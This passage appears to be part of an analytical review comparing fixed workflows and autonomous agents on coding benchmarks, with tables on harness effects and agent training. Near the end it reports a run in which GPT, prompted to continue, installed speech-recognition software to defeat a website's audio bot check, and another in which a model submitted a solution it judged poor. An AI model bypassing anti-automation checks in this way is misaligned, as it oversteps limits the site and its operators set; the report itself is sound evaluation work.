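With the better data, all of Kimi-Dev's earlier training made no measurable difference to the agent. The base checkpoint could evidently learn from good agent runs whatever that training had taught the model about fixing bugs. Yang and colleagues saw a milder version of this on two other benchmarks, one with newer issues and one with nine other programming languages. The checkpoints trained for the pipeline did better with little agent data, but the base and mid-trained ones came closer as the amount grew. Training for the pipeline therefore does help the agent, but mainly by reducing the amount of agent data it needs, and a developer who has plenty of good agent runs may gain nothing from it.

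When trained on SWE-smith runs, the agent was level with the pipeline on single attempts. In the same table, the agent built on Kimi-Dev and trained on better runs scored 56.2%, 8.2 points ahead of the pipeline's 48.0%. *daVinci-Dev* averaged four runs and repaired a few faulty tests in the benchmark, so the true difference may be slightly smaller. Neither configuration had changed except that the agent had learned from better examples, and nobody has trained the pipeline on an equally improved set.

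### The missing cell

The table below gives single-attempt scores for models that started from Qwen2.5-72B-Base. The last row is *daVinci-Dev*'s own model, which was mid-trained for agent work on 68.6 billion tokens of code changes, arranged in the order an agent would work, and on real agent runs.

| Weights | In the pipeline | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Base, fine-tuned on SWE-smith runs | not reported | 38.0% |
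| Kimi-Dev, not adapted | 48.0% | below about 38% |
| Kimi-Dev, fine-tuned on SWE-smith runs | not reported | 48.6% |
| Kimi-Dev, fine-tuned on *daVinci-Dev*'s runs | not reported | 56.2% |
| *daVinci-Dev*'s 72B model | not reported | 58.5% |

The agent column has a score for every row, but the pipeline column has only one. Researchers have tested a pipeline-trained model as an agent, with and without adaptation, but they haven't tested an agent-trained model from the same family in the pipeline. That missing test matters most for judging bounded systems, because most fixed-model comparisons today put an agent-trained model in a pipeline. *daVinci-Dev*'s model would be a good candidate for the test, since it has the same base and size as Kimi-Dev.

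The nearest evidence comes from Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. They tested public checkpoints that other researchers had fine-tuned on agent runs, but without an agent harness. The tasks came from Django, the web framework that supplies 46% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. In a single response, the model had to write a missing function, finish a half-written one, or repair a broken one using the file and an error report. The repair task resembles the editing step of a pipeline that has already found the right file.

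The checkpoints included SWE-agent-LM-32B, which was trained on the same SWE-smith runs as the adapted Kimi-Dev. As a group, they gained little or nothing on these tasks from their agent training. If a real pipeline behaves the same way, fine-tuning on agent runs raises the agent's score but barely changes the pipeline's, and the whole gain then appears as a benefit of autonomy in a fixed-model comparison.

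However, Shibaev and colleagues tested models with fairly light fine-tuning, and larger-scale agent training may carry over better. A version of *daVinci-Dev*'s mid-training raised the 72B model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems answered in one response, from 64.3% to 76.7%. Skill at such problems should also be useful in a pipeline.

The experiment would need fairly little training, since Yang and colleagues needed only 2,000 worked examples to prepare their mid-trained checkpoints for the pipeline's editing step. Someone could run *daVinci-Dev*'s model in Kimi-Dev's pipeline before and after training it on those examples. If its score rose from well below 48% to that level, an unfamiliar format would have been lowering the pipeline's score, as one did when Kimi-Dev first ran as an agent. If its score stayed well below 48%, the model would need more training for the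 pipeline before anyone could compare the pipeline fairly with the agent.

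## Published comparisons of workflows and agents on one model

Several groups have published scores for one model in both a fixed workflow and an agent loop, without training it for either. The results vary widely. The agent led by 43 points on the simplest group of tasks in one study, while the workflow led by 43 points on a set of financial questions in another.

### 2024: a pipeline level with the best agents

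*The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that, in the first systems tried on SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of the issues when a search program chose which code to show it, and about 12.5% in the SWE-agent harness.

Agentless then overtook the open-source agents. Xia and colleagues report that its first version, released in July 2024, fixed 82 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite at $0.34 each. When OpenAI launched SWE-bench Verified a month later, it used Agentless to run GPT-4o, which solved 33% of the benchmark. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) treats that score as the start of the benchmark's history.

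In October 2024, Anthropic reported 49% for its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against a previous best of 45%. Anthropic had built a simple agent harness on the SWE-agent framework, with a short prompt, a shell and a file editor. The model ran until it ended the task itself or filled its 200,000-token context window. In December, Xia and colleagues put the same model into Agentless and solved 50.8% of the tasks.

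The 1.8-point difference amounts to nine issues, well within the usual variation between runs. The pipeline also had the advantage of choosing among many candidate patches, while the agent submitted one. But the agent used a harness that Anthropic had optimised for this model, rewriting tool descriptions wherever the model misinterpreted them.

Anthropic says the upgraded model has better agentic capabilities but has not disclosed what training produced them. The model may therefore have had some agent training and still gained no measurable lead from working as an agent. The set-up affected the scores more than the configuration. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that reruns published systems, lists 38.0% for the same model on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, at least 11 points below both other scores.

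### o3-mini: 39% in the pipeline, 61% with tools

A few months later, OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* reported a much larger gap. o3-mini solved 39% of 477 SWE-bench Verified issues in the Agentless pipeline and 61% in an internal OpenAI harness designed for repeated editing and debugging. The older o1 model solved 48% in Agentless, so o3-mini would have looked worse than o1 on the Agentless scores alone.

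OpenAI used slightly different versions of the model in this comparison, running the launch candidate in Agentless and an unfinished checkpoint with the tools. It also averaged over five tries in Agentless and four with the tools, and scored them differently. In Agentless, it ignored empty patches unless every try produced one, so a model that wrote two correct patches, one wrong patch and two empty ones would score 67% on that issue instead of 40%. This rule could only raise the Agentless score, so the real gap may have been larger than 22 points.

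However, a different pipeline set-up might have closed about half of the gap. Among pipelines that choose from 40 patches, Yang and colleagues list o3-mini with high reasoning effort at 49.3%. OpenAI shows the same figure for o3-mini in a later chart released with its gpt-oss models.

OpenAI has published little about the tools o3-mini trained with, but another test in the system card provides a clue. OpenAI asked its models to reproduce code changes that its own employees had made, using command-line tools and Python. o3-mini scored 0%. It often tried to call a "bash" tool that did not exist, and kept doing so even after repeated examples and error messages. OpenAI suspects that this confusion and poor instruction following caused the low score. o3-mini probably kept calling the tool because it had used one like it in training. If the internal bug-fixing harness offered the tools o3-mini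 expected, part of the 22 points came from familiarity with them.

### Six models tested both ways in 2025

Few newer models have published scores in both configurations. *Swe Bench Verified Agentless* (2026), a page on the benchmark-results site AnotherWrapper, covered 282 models in August 2026 but had an Agentless score for only two. Newer benchmarks often leave out pipelines. *SWE-bench Science* (2026), for example, tests GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and six other models, all in agent harnesses.

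The most useful paired scores are from July 2025, when Moonshot released Kimi K2 and compared it with several rivals on SWE-bench Verified, running each model both in a pipeline and as an agent. In the pipeline, each model wrote a single patch, with no tests to help select it. As an agent, each model had one attempt.

| Model | Agentless | Agent | Agent minus pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39.4% | 34.4% | −5.0 |
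| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 36.6% | 38.8% | +2.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 54.6% | +13.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 65.8% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 53.0% | 72.5% | +19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.2% | 72.7% | +22.5 |

The pipeline scores span 16 points and the agent scores span 38. A team that tested only Qwen3 would have concluded that autonomy makes bug fixing slightly worse, while one that tested only Claude Sonnet 4 would have concluded that it adds over 20 points.

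Agentic training is a plausible reason. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on tens of thousands of tool-use runs, with real and invented tools, and then with reinforcement learning on software tasks that had runnable tests. The Qwen and DeepSeek models in the table were general-purpose models whose developers had emphasized agent work less. But Kimi K2 also beat them by 12 to 15 points in the pipeline, so it was better at fixing bugs in general.

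GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 are a closer pair. They scored 1.4 points apart in the pipeline but 20 points apart as agents, so skill at writing a patch in one attempt can't explain the gap between them as agents. However, the two models may not have used the same agent harness. GPT-4.1's 54.6% matches the score OpenAI had published, and the Claude agent scores came from Anthropic. Moonshot also turned off extended reasoning in its own runs, which could hurt a pipeline more than an agent because the pipeline depends on one good answer.

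### Repairing broken research code

Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026), in *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, found some of the largest gaps in favour of agents. They took five social science papers whose R code reproduced the published results, and broke the code to make 130 test cases. The simplest cases had faults such as a wrong file path or a missing package, and the hardest lacked parts of the analysis. A repair counted only if the code ran and its output matched the original.

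In the bounded configuration, a fixed program ran the script and sent it to the model with the error log. The model returned a corrected script, and the program ran that one, repeating the process for up to five rounds. The fullest version of the prompt also contained the paper, the supporting scripts and detailed instructions. The model therefore got feedback from each run, but it couldn't open files or decide what to run.

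For the autonomous configuration, the researchers put one of their models, Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B, into OpenCode and Claude Code. It could explore the files, edit them and rerun the analysis for up to 20 minutes. These are the success rates for Qwen3-Coder:

| Type of error | Fixed workflow, fullest prompt | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 52.9% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| Intermediate | 55.3% | 76.9% | 91.7% |
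| Structural | 54.2% | 69.2% | 82.1% |

Shah and colleagues attribute the differences to "workflow and control strategy" because the model was the same throughout. They conclude that autonomy and access to the environment are key factors in the agents' success.

Shah and colleagues do not consider how Qwen3-Coder was trained. Alibaba trained it with reinforcement learning on long coding tasks in which it used tools over many turns. Yang and colleagues list it at 69.6% on SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, the highest score among the open models in their comparison. Shah and colleagues chose it for its strong results on practical coding benchmarks, citing SWE-bench as an example. Today's SWE-bench scores come mostly from agents, so choosing a model by them favours one that suits the autonomous configuration.

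The paper's results suggest that Qwen3-Coder was unusually weak in the workflow. With the fullest prompt, it repaired 54.2% of the structural cases, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o and 73.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet GPT-4o, a model from August 2024, is far weaker than Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified, where HAL lists it at 29.8%. Shah and colleagues describe Qwen3-Coder's profile as typical of "more lightweight open models", but it has 480 billion parameters. A better explanation may be that its training prepared it to make small edits with tools, while the workflow required a whole corrected script. The paper doesn't break down the failures by cause, so this is a guess.

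With Gemini, the workflow did slightly better on structural errors than Qwen3-Coder did in OpenCode. That comparison mixes two models and doesn't show how Gemini would do as an agent, but it does show that the workflow itself didn't limit success to about 55%.

Some of the gap is also unrelated to autonomy. Claude Code beat OpenCode by 13 to 15 points, a third to a half of its lead over the workflow, even though both agents let the model choose every action. Qwen3-Coder's developers may have trained it in Claude Code, as they did with its later relative, Qwen3-Coder-Next. The agents could also edit any file, while the workflow prompted the model for one script and apparently stopped once that script ran without an error, even if the output was wrong.

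The two arms may also have covered different cases, since 52.9%, 81.5% and 96.3% can't all be percentages of the same number of simple cases. A few missing cases would not explain gaps this large. Agents are probably better at this job, but the study can't show how much of their lead would remain if the model had been trained on the workflow.

### Fixed workflows that beat an agent-trained model

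Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*. Over about six weeks, they built systems for 19 tasks, including financial questions, medical calculations, trip planning and customer service. They wrote a set of tools for each task. Some were ordinary functions. Others, called pseudo-tools, made a separate call to the model with one narrow question and only the information needed to answer it.

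In the static workflow, a Python program determined when to call each tool. In the autonomous version, the model had the same tools and chose the next one after seeing each result, a pattern known as ReAct (for "reason and act"). Both versions used DeepSeek-V3.1.

The workflows averaged 0.64 and the agents 0.56, with scores mostly measured as the share of correct answers. The workflows cost $0.70 per 100 examples and the agents $1.66. The workflows scored higher on 12 of the 19 tasks and were cheaper on all of them.

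Without two of the tasks, the workflow's average lead over the agent falls from 8 points to 4. On one of them, FinQA, a set of questions about financial tables, the workflow scored 0.75 and the agent 0.32. On the other, a tax calculation, the workflow scored 0.50 and the agent 0.15.

DeepSeek had trained V3.1 for tool use and multi-step agent tasks, and Yang and colleagues list it at 66.0% on SWE-bench Verified in an in-house agent harness. If that training biased the comparison toward the autonomous configuration, as it usually does, the workflows won despite it. This is good evidence that using an agent-trained model doesn't make an autonomous configuration win on every kind of task.

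But the bias may have been small here, or even reversed. Kumar and colleagues report that the agent's tool calls often failed because of errors in syntax or meaning. Their ReAct loop and pseudo-tools were probably unlike anything DeepSeek had used in training, so the agent may have performed worse because the harness was unfamiliar, as Qwen3.5-4B did in Codex.

The workflows also got more human help. The researchers tuned them on validation data, whereas the agent got a default prompt built from the task description. Each workflow therefore included a person's knowledge of how to solve the task, while the agent had to work out the procedure itself. That knowledge is a benefit of writing a workflow, but it isn't an effect of bounding the model.

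In a further experiment on eight of the tasks, the researchers had a model examine recorded runs and create a new set of pseudo-tools from recurring reasoning steps. These tools raised the agent's average from 0.44 to 0.54, almost level with the 0.55 of the handwritten workflows. The cost was far higher, at $11.17 per 100 examples compared with $0.49, although a single task accounts for most of that.

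Kumar and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro write and revise workflows automatically. The best of these averaged 0.76 on the eight tasks. But some contained no calls to a language model, because Gemini had found that ordinary code could solve the problem. The scores of those workflows are better evidence of what the benchmarks require than of how well bounded AI systems perform.

A group of three reasoning puzzles is a fairer test because the researchers saw no such shortcuts there. The best generated workflows averaged 0.73 on these puzzles, and the agent with the new tools averaged 0.71. The workflows cost about a ninth as much.

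So the evidence that the workflows cost less is stronger than the evidence that they are more accurate, at least on tasks where a person can write down the procedure in advance. Many of the 19 tasks are like that, and several hardly need a workflow or an agent. On questions about a small table of penguins, one carefully written prompt with no tools scored 98%, while the workflow scored 63% and the agent 72%.

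Two of the tasks depend on outside tools, as real agent work usually does. On MedAgentBench, which involves looking up information and placing orders in medical records, the workflow scored 0.87 and the agent 0.69. On customer service for a simulated shop, the agent scored 0.56 and the workflow 0.52, a difference of about two conversations out of 54.

### The comparisons side by side

Another comparison is too small to be strong evidence. Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction*, used openPangu-Embedded-7B to find the datasets mentioned in up to 50 conference papers. A fixed workflow produced 158 records, and two agents that could review their results and retry produced 165 and 168. The researchers ran each system once and had no answer key, so some of the extra records may be wrong. The agents also followed a fixed overall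 plan, so they were only partly autonomous.

The gaps below are the agent's result minus the workflow's, in percentage points unless the table gives another unit.

| Model | Known agent training | Workflow | Agent | Gap | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Not disclosed | Agentless | Anthropic's SWE-agent variant | −1.8 | Number of patches; agent harness tuned to the model |
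| o3-mini | Little disclosed | Agentless | OpenAI's internal harness | +22 | Checkpoint; number of tries; treatment of empty patches |
| Six models in Moonshot's comparison | Extensive for Kimi K2; varied or undisclosed for others | Agentless, single patch | Shell and editor tools, or the developer's harness | −5.0 to +22.5 | Agent harness and settings for some models |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Reinforcement learning on long tool-use tasks | Up to five rounds of script repair | OpenCode; Claude Code | +15 to +29; +28 to +43 | File access; time; stopping rule |
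| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Post-training for tools and agent tasks | Handwritten Python workflows | ReAct loop | −8 on average | Human tuning; task knowledge in the workflow |
| openPangu-Embedded-7B | Not established | Fixed extraction steps | Agents with review and retries | +7 and +10 records | Memory; retries; no answer key |

The gap doesn't follow the amount of agent training in any simple way. Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3.1 both had substantial agent training but are at opposite ends of the table, though they also did very different tasks. In Moonshot's comparison, where all the models did the same tasks, those with the best agent skills showed the largest gaps.

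### What changed after 2024

In December 2024, a pipeline matched a leading agent. *Agentic Software Engineering* reports that by mid-2025 the leading agents had passed 70% on SWE-bench Verified, while Kimi-Dev had set the record for pipelines at 60.4%. Developers had begun training models heavily on agent runs between those dates, which may have contributed to the gap. But models also became more capable in general, their usable context grew and harnesses improved, and each of these changes could have helped agents more than pipelines.

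Better general reasoning could help an agent more than a pipeline, even if the model was trained for neither. Suppose a pipeline needs three correct steps in a row and an agent needs 30, and neither can recover from a mistake. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the pipeline succeeds in 0.95³ = 86% of cases and the agent in 0.95³⁰ = 21%. If better reasoning raises the success rate per step to 99%, the pipeline reaches 97% and the agent 74%, gains of 11 and 53 points respectively. Real agents can correct mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but general improvement would still help long runs more.

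Longer context also helps agents more than workflows. Anthropic found that many of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's successful runs took hundreds of turns and more than 100,000 tokens. Agentless uses short prompts, so it would gain much less from a larger window.

Harness developers improved their agents as well. Anthropic tested several ways for the model to edit files and kept string replacement because it was the most reliable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of independent test results, records a major upgrade to its own harness in February 2026. Developers did less of this work on pipelines, so comparing a 2026 agent with Agentless, a 2024 design, partly measures two years of additional engineering on agents.

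Yang and colleagues list scores for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet in SWE-agent, with 49.0% for version 3.5, 62.3% for 3.7 and 72.7% for 4. The harness was at least broadly the same, so most of the 24-point rise probably came from the models. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of it came from agent training and how much from general ability.

The same difficulty arises with DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 38.8% as an agent in Moonshot's test, and five months later DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 66.0% in an in-house harness. Between the two models, DeepSeek added post-training for agent tasks, greatly extended the long-context training, and added a mode for extended reasoning. The harness also changed, so any of these four differences could have contributed to the 27-point rise.

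*Agentic Software Engineering* notes OpenAI's later warning that models had increasingly been exposed to SWE-bench Verified's issues and solutions in their training data. Developers have also left out different sets of issues that would not run reliably. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used 477 of the 500 issues for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Neither problem obviously favours agents, but both make comparisons between scores from different years less certain.

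The evidence for training as a cause comes mainly from the controlled experiments, where it raised one Qwen model's score in OpenHands and another's in Codex by more than 20 points each. Training can therefore produce a change as large as the historical one, but we can't tell from the dates alone how much of the historical change came from training.

Researchers could partly separate the effects of the harness and the model without training anything, by running an older model and a current one in Agentless, a 2024 agent harness and a current agent harness, all with the same context limit. If the older model improved greatly in the current harness, much of the improvement in agents would be due to engineering. If only the newer model did well as an agent, the improvement would be due to its weights. Separating agent training from general ability would still require two checkpoints that differ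 only in their agent training, and for the leading commercial models, only the developers have those.

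## Whether models do best in their developer's own harness

Independent tests give mixed results on whether models do best in their developer's own harness. Claude has some advantage in Claude Code, GPT has almost none in Codex, and both sometimes do better in another developer's harness. If training inside a harness tied a model closely to it, each model should score highest in its own developer's harness.

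### Sixty-six combinations

In October 2026, Li and colleagues paired five models with four harnesses that accept any model: OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, Pi and openJiuwen. They also paired Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra with Codex. Each of the 22 pairings ran on three benchmarks. TUA-Bench has 120 general tasks in a computer terminal, ALE-CLI has 99 tasks from professional work, and they used 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. The first two benchmarks give partial credit, while Terminal-Bench 4 marks each task as pass or fail.

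The researchers requested high reasoning effort throughout and mostly kept each harness's default tools and settings. openJiuwen is a framework rather than a finished agent, so they built a coding agent from its components. The table gives the average scores in percent.

| Benchmark | Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Claude Code or Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 65.2 | 58.8 | 58.2 | 65.4 | 68.9 |
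| | GPT-6 Astra | 61.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 66.4 | 63.7 |
| | GLM-5.3 | 62.9 | 56.2 | 53.6 | 63.0 | – |
| | Kimi K3 | 50.5 | 58.4 | 58.8 | 64.4 | – |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.5 | 51.9 | 57.6 | 62.6 | – |
| ALE-CLI | Claude Opus 5 | 53.1 | 43.5 | 50.2 | 51.3 | 54.3 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 53.9 | 49.0 | 58.5 | 56.7 | 56.3 |
| | GLM-5.3 | 51.7 | 46.1 | 47.8 | 48.3 | – |
| | Kimi K3 | 39.2 | 41.7 | 48.0 | 54.9 | – |
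| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.2 | 40.9 | 47.7 | 50.8 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 | 49.2 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 | 55.6 |
| | GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 41.3 | – |
| | Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 | – |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 7.9 | – |

Claude Code was Claude's best harness on TUA-Bench, by 3.5 points, and on ALE-CLI, by 1.1 points, but it trailed OpenHands by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex was not GPT's best harness on any of the three benchmarks. It trailed openJiuwen by 2.7 points on TUA-Bench, and it trailed Pi by 2.2 points on ALE-CLI and 4.8 points on Terminal-Bench 4.

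Beating the best of four rivals is a hard test, because the highest of four noisy scores is often a lucky one. Against the average of the four, Claude Code was ahead by 7.0, 4.8 and 8.3 points on the three benchmarks. Codex was behind by 0.6 points on the first and ahead by 1.8 and 1.6 on the others. Claude Code therefore seems to be a good harness for Claude, but it may be just as good for other models. Running the other four models in Claude Code would help to test this, but Li and colleagues ran only Claude there.

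Their table allows that check for one developer, DeepSeek, because all five models ran in its DeepSeek Harness. If DeepSeek V4 Pro benefits from running in its developer's harness, it should do better there than the other models do, relative to their own results elsewhere. On TUA-Bench, DeepSeek's model scored 7.0 points lower in DeepSeek Harness than its average in the other three general harnesses, while the other four models scored 1.8 points lower on average. On ALE-CLI, the figures were 9.0 and 6.0 points lower. On Terminal-Bench 4, DeepSeek's model scored 3.7 points higher in DeepSeek Harness and the others 1.2 points higher. DeepSeek's model shows no consistent advantage in its developer's harness, although DeepSeek may not have used this harness in training.

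Which model scores higher can also depend on the harness. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude led GPT by 7.9 points in OpenHands, but trailed it by 12.7 in openJiuwen, 17.5 in DeepSeek Harness and 30.2 in Pi. GPT led by 6.3 points when each model ran in its developer's harness, and by 3.2 points, or two tasks out of 63, when each ran in the harness where it scored highest.

A model might cost less to run in its developer's own harness even when it doesn't score higher there. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Code was the cheapest harness for Claude, at about $12.40 per task, and Codex was the cheapest for GPT, at about $4.60. Claude cost $20.28 per task in Pi and scored 19 points lower. But on the other two benchmarks, Pi was the cheapest harness for both models.

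Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so many of the smaller differences could be chance. On a benchmark of 63 pass-or-fail tasks, chance variation between runs can give each score a standard deviation of up to about 6 points, and the difference between two scores up to about 9. OpenHands leads Claude Code by five tasks, or about 8 points, which chance could easily produce. The 38-point swing in the gap between Claude and GPT combines four scores and has a standard deviation of at most about 13, so it is very unlikely to be chance alone.

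The settings also differed. Codex compacted its history within a window of 272,000 tokens, while Claude Code and OpenHands had windows of a million. For two of the benchmarks, the researchers modified the openJiuwen agent so that, before each call, it gave the model the time remaining. That could help a good deal on TUA-Bench, where each task has a 40-minute limit.

### Timeouts, malformed calls and early endings

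To find out why the same model performed so differently in different harnesses, Li and colleagues compared runs of the same task. In ten pairs of runs from Terminal-Bench 4, they coded 192 points where something had visibly gone wrong. The model initiated the response itself in 180 of them. It usually diagnosed the problem or made a targeted fix, and this worked in 116 of 133 cases. The models were therefore good at repairing errors they could see, and the important difference was often whether the error was visible to them in that harness.

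Pi's shell has no default time limit, so if a command hangs and the model hasn't set one, the harness waits until the task runs out of time. This happened in 34 Pi runs on TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench 4. In one TUA-Bench task, Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image and started an image editor without telling it to quit. In Pi, the command never returned, and Kimi scored zero. In openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake, but the shell stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi worked out what was wrong, found that the editor had already saved the image, and passed.

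OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action too often. This rule ended 55 runs, and only one of them earned any credit. In 48 of the 55, Kimi kept sending an edit call without its required content. On one task, Kimi had designed the fix but sent the same broken call four times, and the run ended before it wrote any code. The same design passed in Pi and openJiuwen.

Models can also hit a limit on how much they write in one turn. Pi then ends the run, while openJiuwen prompts the model to continue from its partial reasoning. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them went on to earn some credit.

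Most of these problems are harness defects that an engineer could fix without changing any weights, by adding a default timeout to Pi or having it continue after a cut-off turn. Some losses have nothing to do with the model or its fit with the harness. Errors in the connection to the model's provider cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 Pi runs on Terminal-Bench 4, and Li and colleagues scored those runs as failures. Excluding them would raise Kimi's score in Pi from 11% to about 19%.

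Training may still have influenced how much each model's results suffered. GPT set its own time limit on 56% to 67% of its shell calls in Pi, so the lack of a default limit affected it less. If OpenAI's training taught GPT that habit, training helped GPT in a harness OpenAI didn't make. Kimi's broken edit calls look more like a mismatch with a tool schema, because Kimi avoided them in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. More training on the OpenHands editor could fix this, but so could a clearer error message or a different tool.

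Claude's low score in Pi on Terminal-Bench 4 could have a similar cause, such as the invented fields that Ronacher found in some Claude models' edit calls. Li and colleagues have released all 6,204 scored runs, so anyone could check this by counting the rejected edits. But Claude also did badly in DeepSeek Harness, so Pi's edit tool probably isn't the whole explanation.

A higher score doesn't always mean better behaviour, either. On one task, GPT encountered a website test meant to keep out automated programs. In all three harnesses, Pi, DeepSeek Harness and openJiuwen, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Pi and DeepSeek Harness ended the run there, with a score of zero. openJiuwen automatically told GPT twice to continue, and GPT then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the test and earned full credit. A company that wants its agents to leave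 such decisions to a person would prefer the runs in Pi and DeepSeek Harness.

### Smaller tests, with and without native harnesses

METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, compared Claude Code and Codex with two harnesses of its own. Its measure, the time horizon, is roughly the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts. People had suspected that METR's results were too low because it didn't use the products that Anthropic and OpenAI had put much effort into improving.

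One of METR's harnesses is a plain ReAct loop. The other, Triframe, has three stages before every action: one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. It then repeatedly resampled the results to see how often each harness would come out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. METR considers neither difference statistically significant.

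METR's results on its own tasks showed no sign of the 9.5-point lead that Opus 4.5 had in Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, so any advantage from the developer's own harness depends on the tasks or on the harness it is compared with.

METR's test was slightly unfair to the native harnesses. Preliminary results had suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR compared Claude Code with ReAct and Codex with Triframe, the stronger of its own two harnesses for each model. METR's integrations with Claude Code and Codex were also a little unpolished. It tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version that OpenAI optimised for Codex, and thinks it plausible that GPT-5-Codex would use the harness much better. However, giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

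The runs also suggest that a native harness can fail to help when no user is present. Developers design Claude Code and Codex mainly for use with a person who checks in, but METR's tasks have no such person. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a report to a nonexistent user, offering to do more work if asked. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. So even when a model is trained and tested in the same harness, the way the harness is used can differ.

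Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 Terminal-Bench Pro tasks in three harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and the OpenHands SDK. For a given model, the share of tasks solved differed between harnesses by at most 8 percentage points, or four tasks, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. Token use per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. Each harness also tended to fail in much the same ways with both models. For example, runs in OpenHands often reached the turn limit, while runs in OpenCode often sat idle until time ran out. Harness defects would produce this pattern, whereas failures caused by a mismatch with training should differ between the models. None of the three harnesses came from the models' developers, so the study can't directly measure whether models do best in their developer's own harness.

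Other studies found much larger harness effects. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports that on Claw-SWE-Bench, which fixed the prompt, budget and workspace, changing the harness moved scores by 27.4 points, nearly as much as changing the model (29.4 points). *Harness-Bench* (2026) runs each of its models in each of seven harnesses on 300 tasks. Li and colleagues report that, in its results, weaker models were more sensitive to the harness and the most common failure was output that broke the required format.

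The first of those findings fits the very low score of NVIDIA's small Qwen model in Codex. But Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted the same pattern before testing models on GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tools, and found something different. On the middle level of difficulty, harness choice moved the score of one Claude Opus model by as much as 28 points, and the most capable Claude model gained the most from structured harnesses, so strength alone doesn't protect a model from harness effects.

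*Harness-Bench* also cites an earlier benchmark, AgencyBench, which found that commercial models do best in their developers' own systems. That conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding for GPT. Differences in tasks may explain some of the disagreement, because even the ranking of models can depend on the tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different harnesses rank models. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, but only 0.15 on a set of web-browsing tasks, with a wide margin of error.

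### A 30-point gap on ARC-AGI-3

One recent result seems to show a model doing much better in its developer's own harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score reflects how many actions the player needs compared with human testers. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a set-up adapted for its developer's models and 70.3% in the standard one.

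The adaptation changes how the harness handles memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the private reasoning from one action to the next and used compaction instead of deleting old history. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

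OpenAI says that it trains its models this way and runs them the same way in ChatGPT and Codex. The standard harness therefore differs from the training conditions, and that mismatch could explain some of the gap. But the standard harness also removes information, and almost any player, however it was trained, would do worse at an unfamiliar game after forgetting its own plans.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports the previous Astra model's scores on the benchmark's semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

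| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

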